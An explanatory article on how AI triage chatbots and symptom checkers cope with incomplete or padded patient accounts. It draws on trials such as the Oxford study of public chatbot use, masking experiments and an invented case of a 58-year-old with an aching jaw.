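# How AI assistants handle missing and irrelevant information in patient intake and triage

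## Patient intake, and the ways a patient's account can go wrong

Patient intake is the collection of a person's complaint, symptoms and medical history before a clinician sees them. Triage is the decision about how urgently that person needs care, and where. In a hospital, a receptionist with a form may handle intake and a nurse may handle triage. Over the telephone or in a chat window, the two often happen together, and the triage decision depends almost entirely on what the person has said, because nobody can see signs such as paleness.

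Triage ends in a disposition, defined as "the triage endpoint that specifies level of care and timeframe" (NHS North East London, *Primary Care 111 feedback for NHS Pathways*). NHS Pathways is the system of questions behind 111, the National Health Service (NHS) helpline in England for urgent problems short of an emergency. It starts with life-threatening problems, which trigger an ambulance, and moves on to conditions with less urgent dispositions (Royal College of General Practitioners, *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*). The five levels in Sweden's national guidelines are immediate assessment, assessment within a few hours, assessment within 24 hours, assessment in the next free slot in office hours, and no assessment for now, where self-care advice is often enough (Ilicki, Edman and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related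 adverse events*).

### Who asks the questions now

Software has done some of this work for years. In a symptom app, a person enters a complaint, answers questions and receives a recommendation about whether and where to seek care. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) call this self-triage in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*. Their examples include NHS 111 online, which dates from 2017, and PatientenNavi, which Germany's Association of Statutory Health Insurance Physicians added to its telephone hotline in 2021. In many such apps, the developers decided in advance which question follows which answer. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* describes a move from this branching logic towards generative AI that adapts the exchange to what the patient says.

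Health services are also adopting AI triage. NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, describes a triage tool in the NHS App that adapts its questions to the patient's answers. The tool then either directs the patient to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians, who set the priority. NHS England expects the tool to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every app user by April 2028.

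Other tools only handle intake. In *Conversational AI for Automated Patient Questionnaire Completion*, Fraile Navarro and Peleg (2026) describe a chatbot they built to take people with back pain through a standard 41-item questionnaire, one topic at a time. It gives no medical advice. They also cite a chatbot that prepared patients for specialist appointments in a trial with more than 2,000 participants.

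ChatGPT is the largest channel, although nobody set it up for patient intake. More than 300 million people a week bring it health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Many of those questions concern lab results or diets, but a person who types that their jaw aches and asks what to do wants a disposition, meaning advice on what care to seek and how soon. OpenAI says it is still improving how its models ask for missing context and recognise when someone may need professional care.

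A rule-based app asks about breathlessness because its developers wrote that question into the path. A chatbot has no such path unless someone supplies one. It uses a large language model, which is a program that continues text. The model takes the text it has been given (the developer's instructions, the patient's message, the conversation so far), splits it into short pieces called tokens, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Training set the numbers used in this calculation, first on a vast quantity of writing and then on examples and ratings of good replies. Many current models produce written reasoning before the reply, by the same procedure. The procedure does not stop when a fact is missing, and the prose is as fluent with half a history as with a whole one.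 The model can ask a question instead of answering, but only where its training and instructions have made a question a likely enough continuation. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* calls the output of general-purpose models "triage-like recommendations", which seems about right, because the reply has the form of a triage decision whether or not the message contained the grounds for one.

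### Two errors with unequal costs

Under-triage means recommending care that is less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage means recommending care that is more urgent. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) describes how under-triage can delay the recognition of serious illness and so contribute to deterioration or death that treatment might have prevented. It also describes how over-triage takes up staff and beds and worsens the crowding that harms other patients.

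Let *p* be the probability that a case is an emergency, *U* the harm of missing an emergency and *O* the harm of sending a needless ambulance. Sending an ambulance does less expected harm when *p* × *U* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *O*, or when *p* is greater than *O* / (*U* + *O*). If missing an emergency is 99 times as bad as sending a needless ambulance, the threshold is 1%, and an assistant that follows this rule will send ambulances to many people who turn out to be fine. There are no agreed values for *U* and *O*, so the 1% is only an illustration. The general pattern fits what Kopka and colleagues say of symptom apps, which tend to avoid risk. They say the apps often recommend more urgent care than necessary and under-triage fewer users as a result.

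An assistant could eliminate under-triage of jaw pain by sending everyone who reports it to hospital, but it would no longer be doing triage, and sicker people in the same department would wait longer. To reduce both under-triage and over-triage, the assistant needs to know more about the case, which is why the contents of the patient's message matter so much.

### A 58-year-old with an aching jaw

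The patient in the table is invented. All four messages come from the same person on the same morning, and each ends with a question about what to do.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Complete | I'm 58 and my jaw is aching. It came on this morning while I was climbing the stairs, and I was sweating. |
| Missing the decisive fact | I'm 58 and my jaw is aching. It came on this morning. |
| Complete but padded | I'm 58 and my jaw is aching. My daughter gets married on Saturday and I've been up late with the seating plan. It came on this morning while I was climbing the stairs, and I was sweating. I've also just changed my toothpaste. |
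| Padded and missing the decisive fact | I'm 58 and my jaw is aching. My daughter gets married on Saturday and I've been up late with the seating plan. It came on this morning. I've also just changed my toothpaste. |

The stairs and the sweating matter because heart problems can cause jaw pain. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, describes the pain of angina (a heart short of blood) as a constricting discomfort in the chest, neck, shoulders, jaw or arms. Exertion brings it on, and rest relieves it within about five minutes. This patient's ache began on the stairs and has not gone away. NICE says the signs of an acute coronary syndrome, such as a heart attack, include pain in the chest or in areas such as the jaw that lasts longer than 15 minutes, and chest pain with marked sweating. If a clinician suspects such a syndrome, a patient with current chest pain needs emergency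 referral to hospital. So does a patient who has had chest pain in the last 12 hours if a heart tracing (an ECG) is abnormal or unavailable, as it would be for someone typing into a phone on the landing.

NICE wrote those rules for people with chest pain, and this patient reports none. However, the NHS's *Symptoms* page on heart attacks, last reviewed in July 2023, states that some people have jaw pain without chest pain, and that anyone who suspects a heart attack should call 999, the British emergency number, immediately. The right disposition for the complete message is therefore an ambulance. Without the stairs and the sweating, the message could easily describe a bad tooth, and a dental appointment would look sensible.

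### Missing, extraneous and wrong information

Information is missing if the message lacks it and adding it could change the right disposition, and extraneous if the message contains it and removing it would not change the right disposition. When the task is to name a condition, both definitions use the diagnosis instead of the disposition. The stairs and the sweating are missing from the second message in the table. The wedding and the toothpaste are extraneous, although they can seem relevant because stress and sore gums would be harmless explanations for the jaw symptom.

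This is narrower than the everyday idea of completeness. Even the complete message leaves out blood pressure, smoking and family history. A hospital doctor will want all of them, but no answer about them would change the decision to send an ambulance, so they are not missing for triage. In the arithmetic above, a fact is missing when learning it could move *p* across the threshold.

Ilicki and colleagues applied much the same test when they checked a Swedish symptom app against vignettes, which are written patient cases with answers that clinicians have agreed on. They dropped a vignette if the urgency depended on something it did not state. One excluded vignette described a 26-year-old woman with a cough, a heavy feeling in the chest and unspecified breathing complaints. The app asked whether she had trouble breathing at rest, when walking, or during minor or normal physical activity. The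 urgency depended on the answer, which the vignette did not give, so no single disposition was correct.

When a vignette lacked some details but was still usable, the same researchers had the doctors who played the patients follow default rules. If the case didn't describe the onset, they were to assume it was sudden, and if the app asked about a symptom the case didn't mention, they could deny having it. These rules simplify a test, but applying them to real patients would be a mistake. Not mentioning sweating is no evidence of dry skin, and real patients do leave out decisive facts. An assistant that treats an unmentioned symptom as absent may therefore add a false statement to the patient's account.

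False statements are a separate problem, because an answer can be complete and relevant but still wrong. In a pilot of the back-pain chatbot with four users and 40 conversations, Fraile Navarro and Peleg found that it sometimes accepted answers without a common-sense check. When it asked for height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, one user entered them in the opposite order, and the chatbot accepted a height of 59 centimetres and a weight of 165 kilograms. The developers suspect that the cause is language models' known weakness with numbers, and suggest using separate code to check such values. They used GPT-4o for the early versions and GPT-5 for the later ones, and do not say which model accepted the figures. The pilot shows that this error can happen, but is too small to show how often.

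In the same pilot, the chatbot filled in an answer that the user hadn't given. The user, who was asked about four aspects of sleep, said she had some problems falling asleep. The chatbot recorded "somewhat" both for falling asleep and for problems with sleep in general. Fraile Navarro and Peleg describe this as reasoning that completes missing information. The guess may well have been correct, but an inferred answer looks the same on the form as one the patient gave, so a clinician who reads it later has no reason to ask again. As a partial safeguard, the chatbot shows the user a summary after each topic, marks its confidence in green, amber or red, and lets the user make corrections.

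The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An assistant can ask about missing information and ignore irrelevant details, but the swapped numbers call for a plausibility check or for reading the answer back. Ilicki and colleagues separated the categories for a similar reason. They set aside individual runs with erroneous input as well as the vignettes that lacked information. In one of those runs, a doctor playing a woman with a painful, swollen arm after surgery reported sudden weakness in it. The weakness was not in the vignette, and adding it raised the urgency from a few hours to immediate.

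### Why the test is hard to apply in advance

A vignette writer knows the right disposition and can work backwards to the facts that determine it. An assistant has to find the disposition while judging which facts are relevant, and one judgment depends on the other.

Suppose the patient had left out the stairs and the sweating but added that it hurts to brush their hair. That detail could turn a dental appointment into an urgent medical one, though it is easily mistaken for chatter beside mentions of a seating plan and a new toothpaste. Arthritis UK's *Giant cell arteritis (GCA)* lists painful hair-brushing among the signs of an inflammation of the arteries that also causes jaw pain on chewing. The condition is very rare below the age of 50, and this patient is 58. The NHS's *Temporal arteritis* page, which uses another name for the condition, advises anyone who suspects it to seek an urgent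 GP appointment or help from 111, because without quick treatment it can lead to blindness or a stroke.

The same remark would change nothing in the complete message, because the ambulance is coming anyway, and it would lose most of its significance in a message from a 28-year-old. Software therefore can't use a fixed list to strip out irrelevant details beforehand, because whether a detail is relevant depends on everything else in the message. It can also depend on what the patient has yet to say. Here the hairbrush matters mainly because it prompts the reader to ask whether the jaw hurts more when the patient chews. A reader thinking only of teeth would ask that for a different reason or not at all.

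### What the assistant can do with an incomplete message

The assistant can simply answer the short message, which gives the ache, the age and little else. "See a dentist this week" may suit most people who would write those words, but it would be dangerous for this patient. "Call an ambulance" would protect this patient but over-triage the people who only have a toothache.

It can also ask a clarifying question to get a fact it lacks before it answers. "What were you doing when it started, and did you notice anything else?" would probably prompt the patient to mention the stairs and the sweating, while "Which tooth is it?" would take just as long without doing so. Every question delays the advice a little, which matters if the patient is having a heart attack, and some people will leave the chat before the last question.

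A third option is deferral, in which the assistant hands the case to a clinician instead of answering. The NHS App tool can do this by passing the information it has gathered to the patient's practice. But deferral requires an available clinician, and someone using a consumer chatbot at midnight may not have one.

The remaining option is a conditional answer, such as "This may well be a tooth, but if the ache came on with effort, or if you are sweating or short of breath, call an ambulance now." One reply then serves people in different circumstances without another round of questions. An assistant can also give the warning first and ask its question afterwards. The NHS's *Heart attack* page, reviewed in March 2026, gives conditional advice in two lists, "Call 999 if" and "Call NHS 111 if". However, patients must apply the conditions themselves, and can apply only those the writer thought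 to include. The 999 list covers chest pain that spreads to the jaw, but neither list has a line that fits the invented patient, who was sweating on the stairs with an aching jaw and no chest pain.

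## What people leave out: the Oxford trial of chatbots for self-triage

The 58-year-old's short message left out the stairs and the sweating. From August to October 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford tested how well members of the public supply such facts when a chatbot helps them choose what care to seek. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

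### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that could arise at home, and revised each one until they agreed on the best level of care for the patient to seek. The conditions included gallstones, renal colic (the pain of a kidney stone) and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). In the haemorrhage scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Every scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history. Some of these details were irrelevant, so participants had to pick out the relevant facts themselves, as patients do.

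The 1,298 participants were UK adults, recruited through an online research platform to resemble the national population. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. Three of the groups could each chat for as long as they liked with one language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

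Participants chose the service they needed on a five-point scale: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Their choice was correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. They were also asked to name every medical condition they considered relevant. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the diagnoses they would consider, and the researchers pooled their lists. The researchers marked an answer correct if it included at least one condition from the pooled list. They accepted misspellings and did not penalize wrong guesses.

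The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to each model, with the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

### The models alone and the people using them

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Chose the right disposition when given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when chatting with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
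| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

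The gap was smaller for dispositions. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, while the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Across the whole trial, 43% of dispositions were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. All four groups tended to under-triage, or underestimate the urgency.

For triage, the disposition matters more than the name of the condition, because a person who is wrong about the condition but calls an ambulance still gets to hospital. The contrast between 95% and 34% therefore makes the practical loss look larger than it was. It also draws attention away from the models' own weakness at triage. Even if participants had given GPT-4o every detail and followed its advice, about a third of their dispositions would have been wrong. Kopka and colleagues' review of earlier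 studies, which used different cases, found accuracies of 57.8% to 76.0% for language models and 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. GPT-4o's score is within the range for language models, while Llama 3 and Command R+ are below it.

People who used GPT-4o were nonetheless more willing than the control group to recommend a chatbot to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer got lost

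A relevant condition could be missing from a participant's final answer for two reasons. The model might never have mentioned it, perhaps because the participant left out the symptoms that pointed to it, or the model might have mentioned it and the participant left it out. To separate these, Bean and colleagues extracted the conditions that the models named in each conversation. A relevant one came up in about 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. The average was 69%, 26 percentage points below what the models achieved with the full scenario. The share of final answers that included a relevant condition was at least another 34 points lower.

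The 26 points probably overstate how much participants failed to say, because the questions also differed. In the direct test, the researchers asked the models for the relevant conditions. Participants asked whatever they liked, and several relied mainly on closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which are likely to get a reply about stress.

Even so, omissions were common. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting, and the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario, for example, did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.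 With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. At least one participant seems to have held back information deliberately, in order to check the model's suggestions against it later.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it expanded on a single term in the message that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the model gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

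The larger loss came between the chatbot's suggestions and participants' answers, partly because participants had trouble telling which suggestions were correct. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the researchers add that participants did not always notice the right diagnosis or remember it when they wrote their answer.

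*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial from March 2024 in which 600 people read a written case and decided whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. They then saw advice on that case from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom app, and decided again. The researchers had entered the cases themselves, so participants could not leave anything out. Accuracy barely changed among people who saw ChatGPT's advice, from 54.8% to 54.2%, but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's.

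Omitted symptoms can't explain why ChatGPT didn't improve participants' decisions. Either its advice was no better than their own judgment, or they made poor use of it. In interviews for the same study, some people complained of generic responses and others found the amount of information overwhelming. The result for Ada is encouraging because it shows that software can improve these decisions when it receives the full details of the case.

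### Two accounts of the same headache

Two participants in the Oxford trial sent GPT-4o very similar messages about the haemorrhage scenario. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One received advice to lie down in a dark room, while the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme example of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the participant who received the correct advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so the first message lacked an important fact, much as the jaw-pain message lacked the sweating.

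Even without the missing word, GPT-4o should not have suggested resting in a dark room instead of getting help. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario. GPT-4o could also have asked how the headache began. A single pair of conversations does not prove that the missing word caused the bad advice. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so the same message can draw different replies. To test whether the word mattered, a researcher would have to send both versions many times and compare the answers.

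### Why simulated patients did better

Developers have faster ways to test a medical chatbot than a trial with people. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these methods would have predicted the results of their trial.

The first was an exam of 236 questions on relevant conditions, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of about 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

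The second was a simulated patient. GPT-4o received a scenario and instructions to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and invent no symptoms. It then consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the human participants. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the human results.

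The test with simulated patients was too easy, and it also barely identified which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on a scenario, people scored on average only two to three points higher for dispositions and no higher for conditions. The margins of error were wide, but there was little sign of a useful relationship.

The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they chose the right disposition either in all ten attempts or in none. Human participants given the same scenario described it in different ways, and some left out the important part. Telling GPT-4o to have no medical knowledge cannot remove what it learned in training, so its messages may well have favoured the symptoms a doctor would want to hear about. A more realistic simulated patient might behave more like real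 people, but good results with one like this are weak evidence of how a chatbot will perform with the public.

### Writing to a chatbot instead of a doctor

Nobody in the Oxford trial described their symptoms to a doctor, so the trial could not show whether people tell a chatbot less than they would tell a clinician. Reis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*. They randomly assigned 500 people to write symptom reports about common conditions for either an AI chatbot or a human physician. A language model scored how useful each report was for judging urgency, using measures that physicians had validated, and the reports for the chatbot scored lower.

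Reports for the chatbot were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for the doctor, according to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). The two complaints were unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time.

The difference is 27 characters, about a tenth of the report. The researchers consider it large enough to matter in practice, and details such as "It came on suddenly" (19 characters) or "and I was sweating" (18) are shorter than that. But an average length can't show which facts people dropped, and some reports may be shorter only because they lack a greeting. The lower usefulness scores are better evidence that people left out something relevant, though they don't show how many triage decisions would change as a result. The experiment also measured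 only the difference between two audiences, so it would not detect facts that people forget to tell doctors as well.

The researchers think a main reason people leave out details is likely "uniqueness neglect", the belief that an AI will match people to standard patterns and miss what is particular about them. Someone who expects this has little reason to describe those particulars. The researchers suggest that doubts about the AI's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy may also contribute. They propose showing users examples of good descriptions and having the chatbot ask for missing details.

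Reluctance can't be the whole explanation. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) describes users who thought about each word before pressing enter and tried to judge whether their description was "good enough", but without medical training they had no reliable way to tell.

### What people mention late, or in another chat

People make similar omissions in real conversations with chatbots. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two large public datasets of chats with language models. Some users asked for a diagnosis or treatment and only later disclosed relevant history. Others asked for recommendations, then revealed that a clinician had already ruled those options out. One patient asked how to reduce a lab value and later mentioned that the clinician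 had called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

The researchers give examples of users disclosing details late but don't report how often this happened. They report that 55% of the conversations ended after a single exchange. Many of those were probably general questions that needed no personal details, but where details did matter, the user did not send a second message to add them.

Users also asked leading questions, such as whether a specific drug would work for their condition. These made up about 23% of messages asking about treatment. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them, and each judged that about a third asked about an inappropriate treatment, although they agreed on only 18. Like the question about stress in the Oxford trial, these questions direct the model towards the user's own theory, and a model that tends to agree with users may never get to the facts that contradict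 that theory.

Sometimes the missing fact is in an earlier conversation. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who had donated their full histories. A language model rated the safety of the replies twice, first without any background and then with a profile of what the user had disclosed in previous chats. About one in four conversations rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe with it. Fitness conversations changed the most, moving from among the safest to among the riskiest once the user's medical conditions were taken into account. Advice on fasting or heavy lifting may be fine for most adults but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or a history of surgery.

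A language model made these risk ratings, and there is no record of whether anyone came to harm. The profiles also contain what ChatGPT could plausibly have known, but it may not have had access to all of it in every chat. Still, people do not seem to repeat their medical history each time they ask a question, just as they wouldn't with a doctor who has their notes.

### Acted symptoms and old models

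Participants in the Oxford trial read about symptoms they didn't have, were paid £2.25, and faced no consequences if they answered carelessly. A patient in real pain doesn't need to look up where it hurts and may try harder to get good advice. On the other hand, participants had a written account of every important fact, while a real patient has to notice those facts first and may be frightened or exhausted. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

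The best evidence on this point comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which studied people with symptoms of their own. It randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions to draw out more information. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a clinician. The four questioning versions were about 28% more accurate on average, and each beat the user-led one. It seems that people with real symptoms also leave out useful information, and that a chatbot can recover some of it by asking.

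However, the study measured only what the chatbot put on its list, while the larger loss of accuracy in the Oxford trial came after the model had named the right condition. The study also relied on the minority of participants who reported a diagnosis, and it did not test whether participants chose the right level of care.

People seem willing to answer questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) studied 163 people with their own health concerns. Those interviewed valued a chatbot that asked for context, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded comparison, 130 participants rated a version designed to ask questions higher than standard Gemini 2.5 Flash for helpfulness and relevance. These ratings measure satisfaction, which can be high even when the advice is wrong.

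The age of the models is a more serious limitation. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were current in 2024, and their scores are now out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models, so it is unknown how much of the gap between model and user remains.

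Some later studies cover parts of the question. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes, without human users. The best reached 78%. Newer models did no better overall, although reasoning models such as o4-mini were better at recognising cases suited to self-care. These models are now out of date too. In the donated conversations, which run to February 2026, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk replies rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. But users were not randomly assigned to models, so part of the rise could reflect people asking ChatGPT harder questions as they came to rely on it.

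*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, July 2026), the most recent test, looked directly at how models respond to an incomplete opening message. It tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four scripted cases. Without special instructions, the models asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in eight of their 12 first replies. But in nine of the 12, they also gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything. A patient who feels reassured by that advice may never get to the questions.

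One patient opened by saying they were throwing up and suspected food poisoning. They also had diabetes and had skipped their insulin, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood, but these facts came only later in the script. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. The researchers also ran this case with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. In one of three runs, diabetes came up before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice, the models stopped giving early self-care advice, but diabetes did not come up in any of the three runs.

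The models did better with a patient whose sore calf might have been a blood clot. The long car journey that raised the risk came up in all six runs. In both cases, once the decisive facts came up, every model identified the danger and recommended more urgent care. Four cases with one run per model and condition are far too few to estimate how often today's chatbots miss such facts, but the vomiting case shows that a model can have the relevant medical knowledge and still not ask the question needed to apply it.

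## What happens when facts are removed from a complete case

When a chatbot gives bad advice in a real conversation, as one did about the headache in Bean and colleagues' trial, it is hard to tell whether a missing fact was the cause. Masking removes most of that uncertainty. A researcher takes cases with known answers, deletes one kind of fact from each, and compares the model's accuracy on the complete and masked versions. Because the rest of each case stays the same, a drop in accuracy over many cases can be attributed to the deletion.

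### Deleting one category at a time

In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) removed facts from 469 diagnostic cases before testing a system that asks follow-up questions. The cases came from two collections of exam-style questions and from the Image Challenge, a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A language model sorted the facts of each case under six headings: symptoms, past medical history, social history, physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from December 2024, then diagnosed the complete case and diagnosed it again with one heading blank.

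| Category deleted | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| Laboratory findings | −19.8 percentage points |
| Imaging results | −16.6 percentage points |
| Symptoms | −7.2 percentage points |
| Physical examination | −7.1 percentage points |

In the worst condition, removing facts lowered the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points and raised the number of misdiagnoses by about 54%. These figures imply that the model was right in only about 46% of complete cases and 17% of incomplete ones.

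The two largest losses, from removing blood results and scans, are a poor guide to what happens when a patient leaves something out, because someone typing at home usually has neither. Most triage decisions also do not depend on blood results.

The loss from deleting symptoms is closer to the patient's situation, but it is hard to apply directly. Without the symptoms, Llama could still use any examination findings, blood results and scans in the case. A person at home gives the chatbot little except symptoms, so leaving out an important one could easily cause a loss of more than seven points.

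The ranking also depends on who wrote the cases, because a picture quiz is built around an image and exam writers often put the deciding clue in a laboratory value. Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, ran a similar test on eight now-outdated models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They deleted one of six categories of information at a time from multiple-choice questions. In MedQA, the licensing questions that Bean and colleagues also used, accuracy fell most without examination findings or test results. In Medbullets, a set of harder cases, it fell most without the history, meaning details a patient can supply, such as the main complaint, when it began and how long it had lasted. Removing age and other demographic details had the next largest effect in Medbullets but made little difference in MedQA.

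Neither test gave the model a good way to report that something was missing. Lim and colleagues kept the answer options and asked for the decision before the explanation, so a model could pick the right condition from the list without the facts that pointed to it. A lower score shows that the deleted facts mattered, but not whether the model could have detected that they were missing.

Lim and colleagues also tested adding a wrong opinion to the question, telling the models either that other physicians had ruled out the correct answer or only that those physicians thought it might be wrong. The confident version hurt the models' performance more, especially when the physicians were described as experienced. A real patient can both omit a fact and add a wrong opinion, for instance by leaving out the sweating and saying that a friend who is a nurse has ruled out a heart problem.

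### Cases revealed in stages

Doctors rarely get a whole case at once. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, one step at a time. The models first answered questions about the differential diagnosis (the conditions that could explain the findings so far), then about which tests to order, the final diagnosis and how to manage the patient.

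Failure rates often exceeded 80% on the differential diagnosis and were lowest on the final diagnosis. According to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study, all the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information.

The questions asked for every option that applied, and an answer counted as a failure unless it included all the correct options and no incorrect ones. A list with four of the five right conditions counted the same as a list with none, so an 80% failure rate does not mean that the models missed the patient's disease 80% of the time. If a question has eight options and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole question right only 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of the time, a failure rate of 83%.

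The paper's other figures look much less alarming. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and accuracy on the differential diagnosis was an estimated 21 percentage points or so lower than on the final diagnosis, based on a regression.

The question changed along with the information, so this was also not a masking test. Listing every plausible condition is harder than naming one, even with all the facts. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to ask the same question at every stage.

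Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle too early on a single answer. They may well be right, but the failure rate can't establish this, because it counts lists that are too long as failures along with lists that are too short. For triage, it would be more useful to know how often the lists included the dangerous conditions. The failure rate treats leaving out a heart attack the same as leaving out a strained muscle, although only the missed heart attack is likely to be fatal.

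The weakness on early lists is not new. *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, a 2023 study, used 36 cases from the same manual and scored ChatGPT by its share of correct responses. It also found that ChatGPT did best at the final diagnosis (76.9%) and worst at the initial differential. The 2026 study included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. Models built for reasoning did better than the rest, so these results probably understate what the same models could do with reasoning on.

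### Why a model can miss a gap

A model may answer an incomplete case instead of pointing out the gap partly because it fills the gap with the most common case. If a message mentions only a 58-year-old's aching jaw, the model is likely to reply about teeth, because an aching jaw usually has a harmless cause. The reply can assume a dental problem without saying so, and the patient may not notice.

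Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured defaults of this kind in a different setting. They left requirements out of developers' instructions for tasks such as travel advice, then checked whether the models met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather, the figure was 22.9%. Defaults seem to work best for what is usual, so they may not cover the unusual fact that makes a jaw ache an emergency.

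Missing facts are also hard to notice because nothing in the text marks their absence. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Answers were scored with F1, which penalises both missed lines and false alarms; 100% means there were neither. The best average was 71.2%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, although a simple program could do the task. Three of the models were also tested on finding lines from Harry Potter inserted into documents with nothing deleted. They scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

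Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to weigh. To test this, they put a placeholder such as "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. With that wording, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%. Across three models and two kinds of placeholder, the average relative increase in score was 35.7%.

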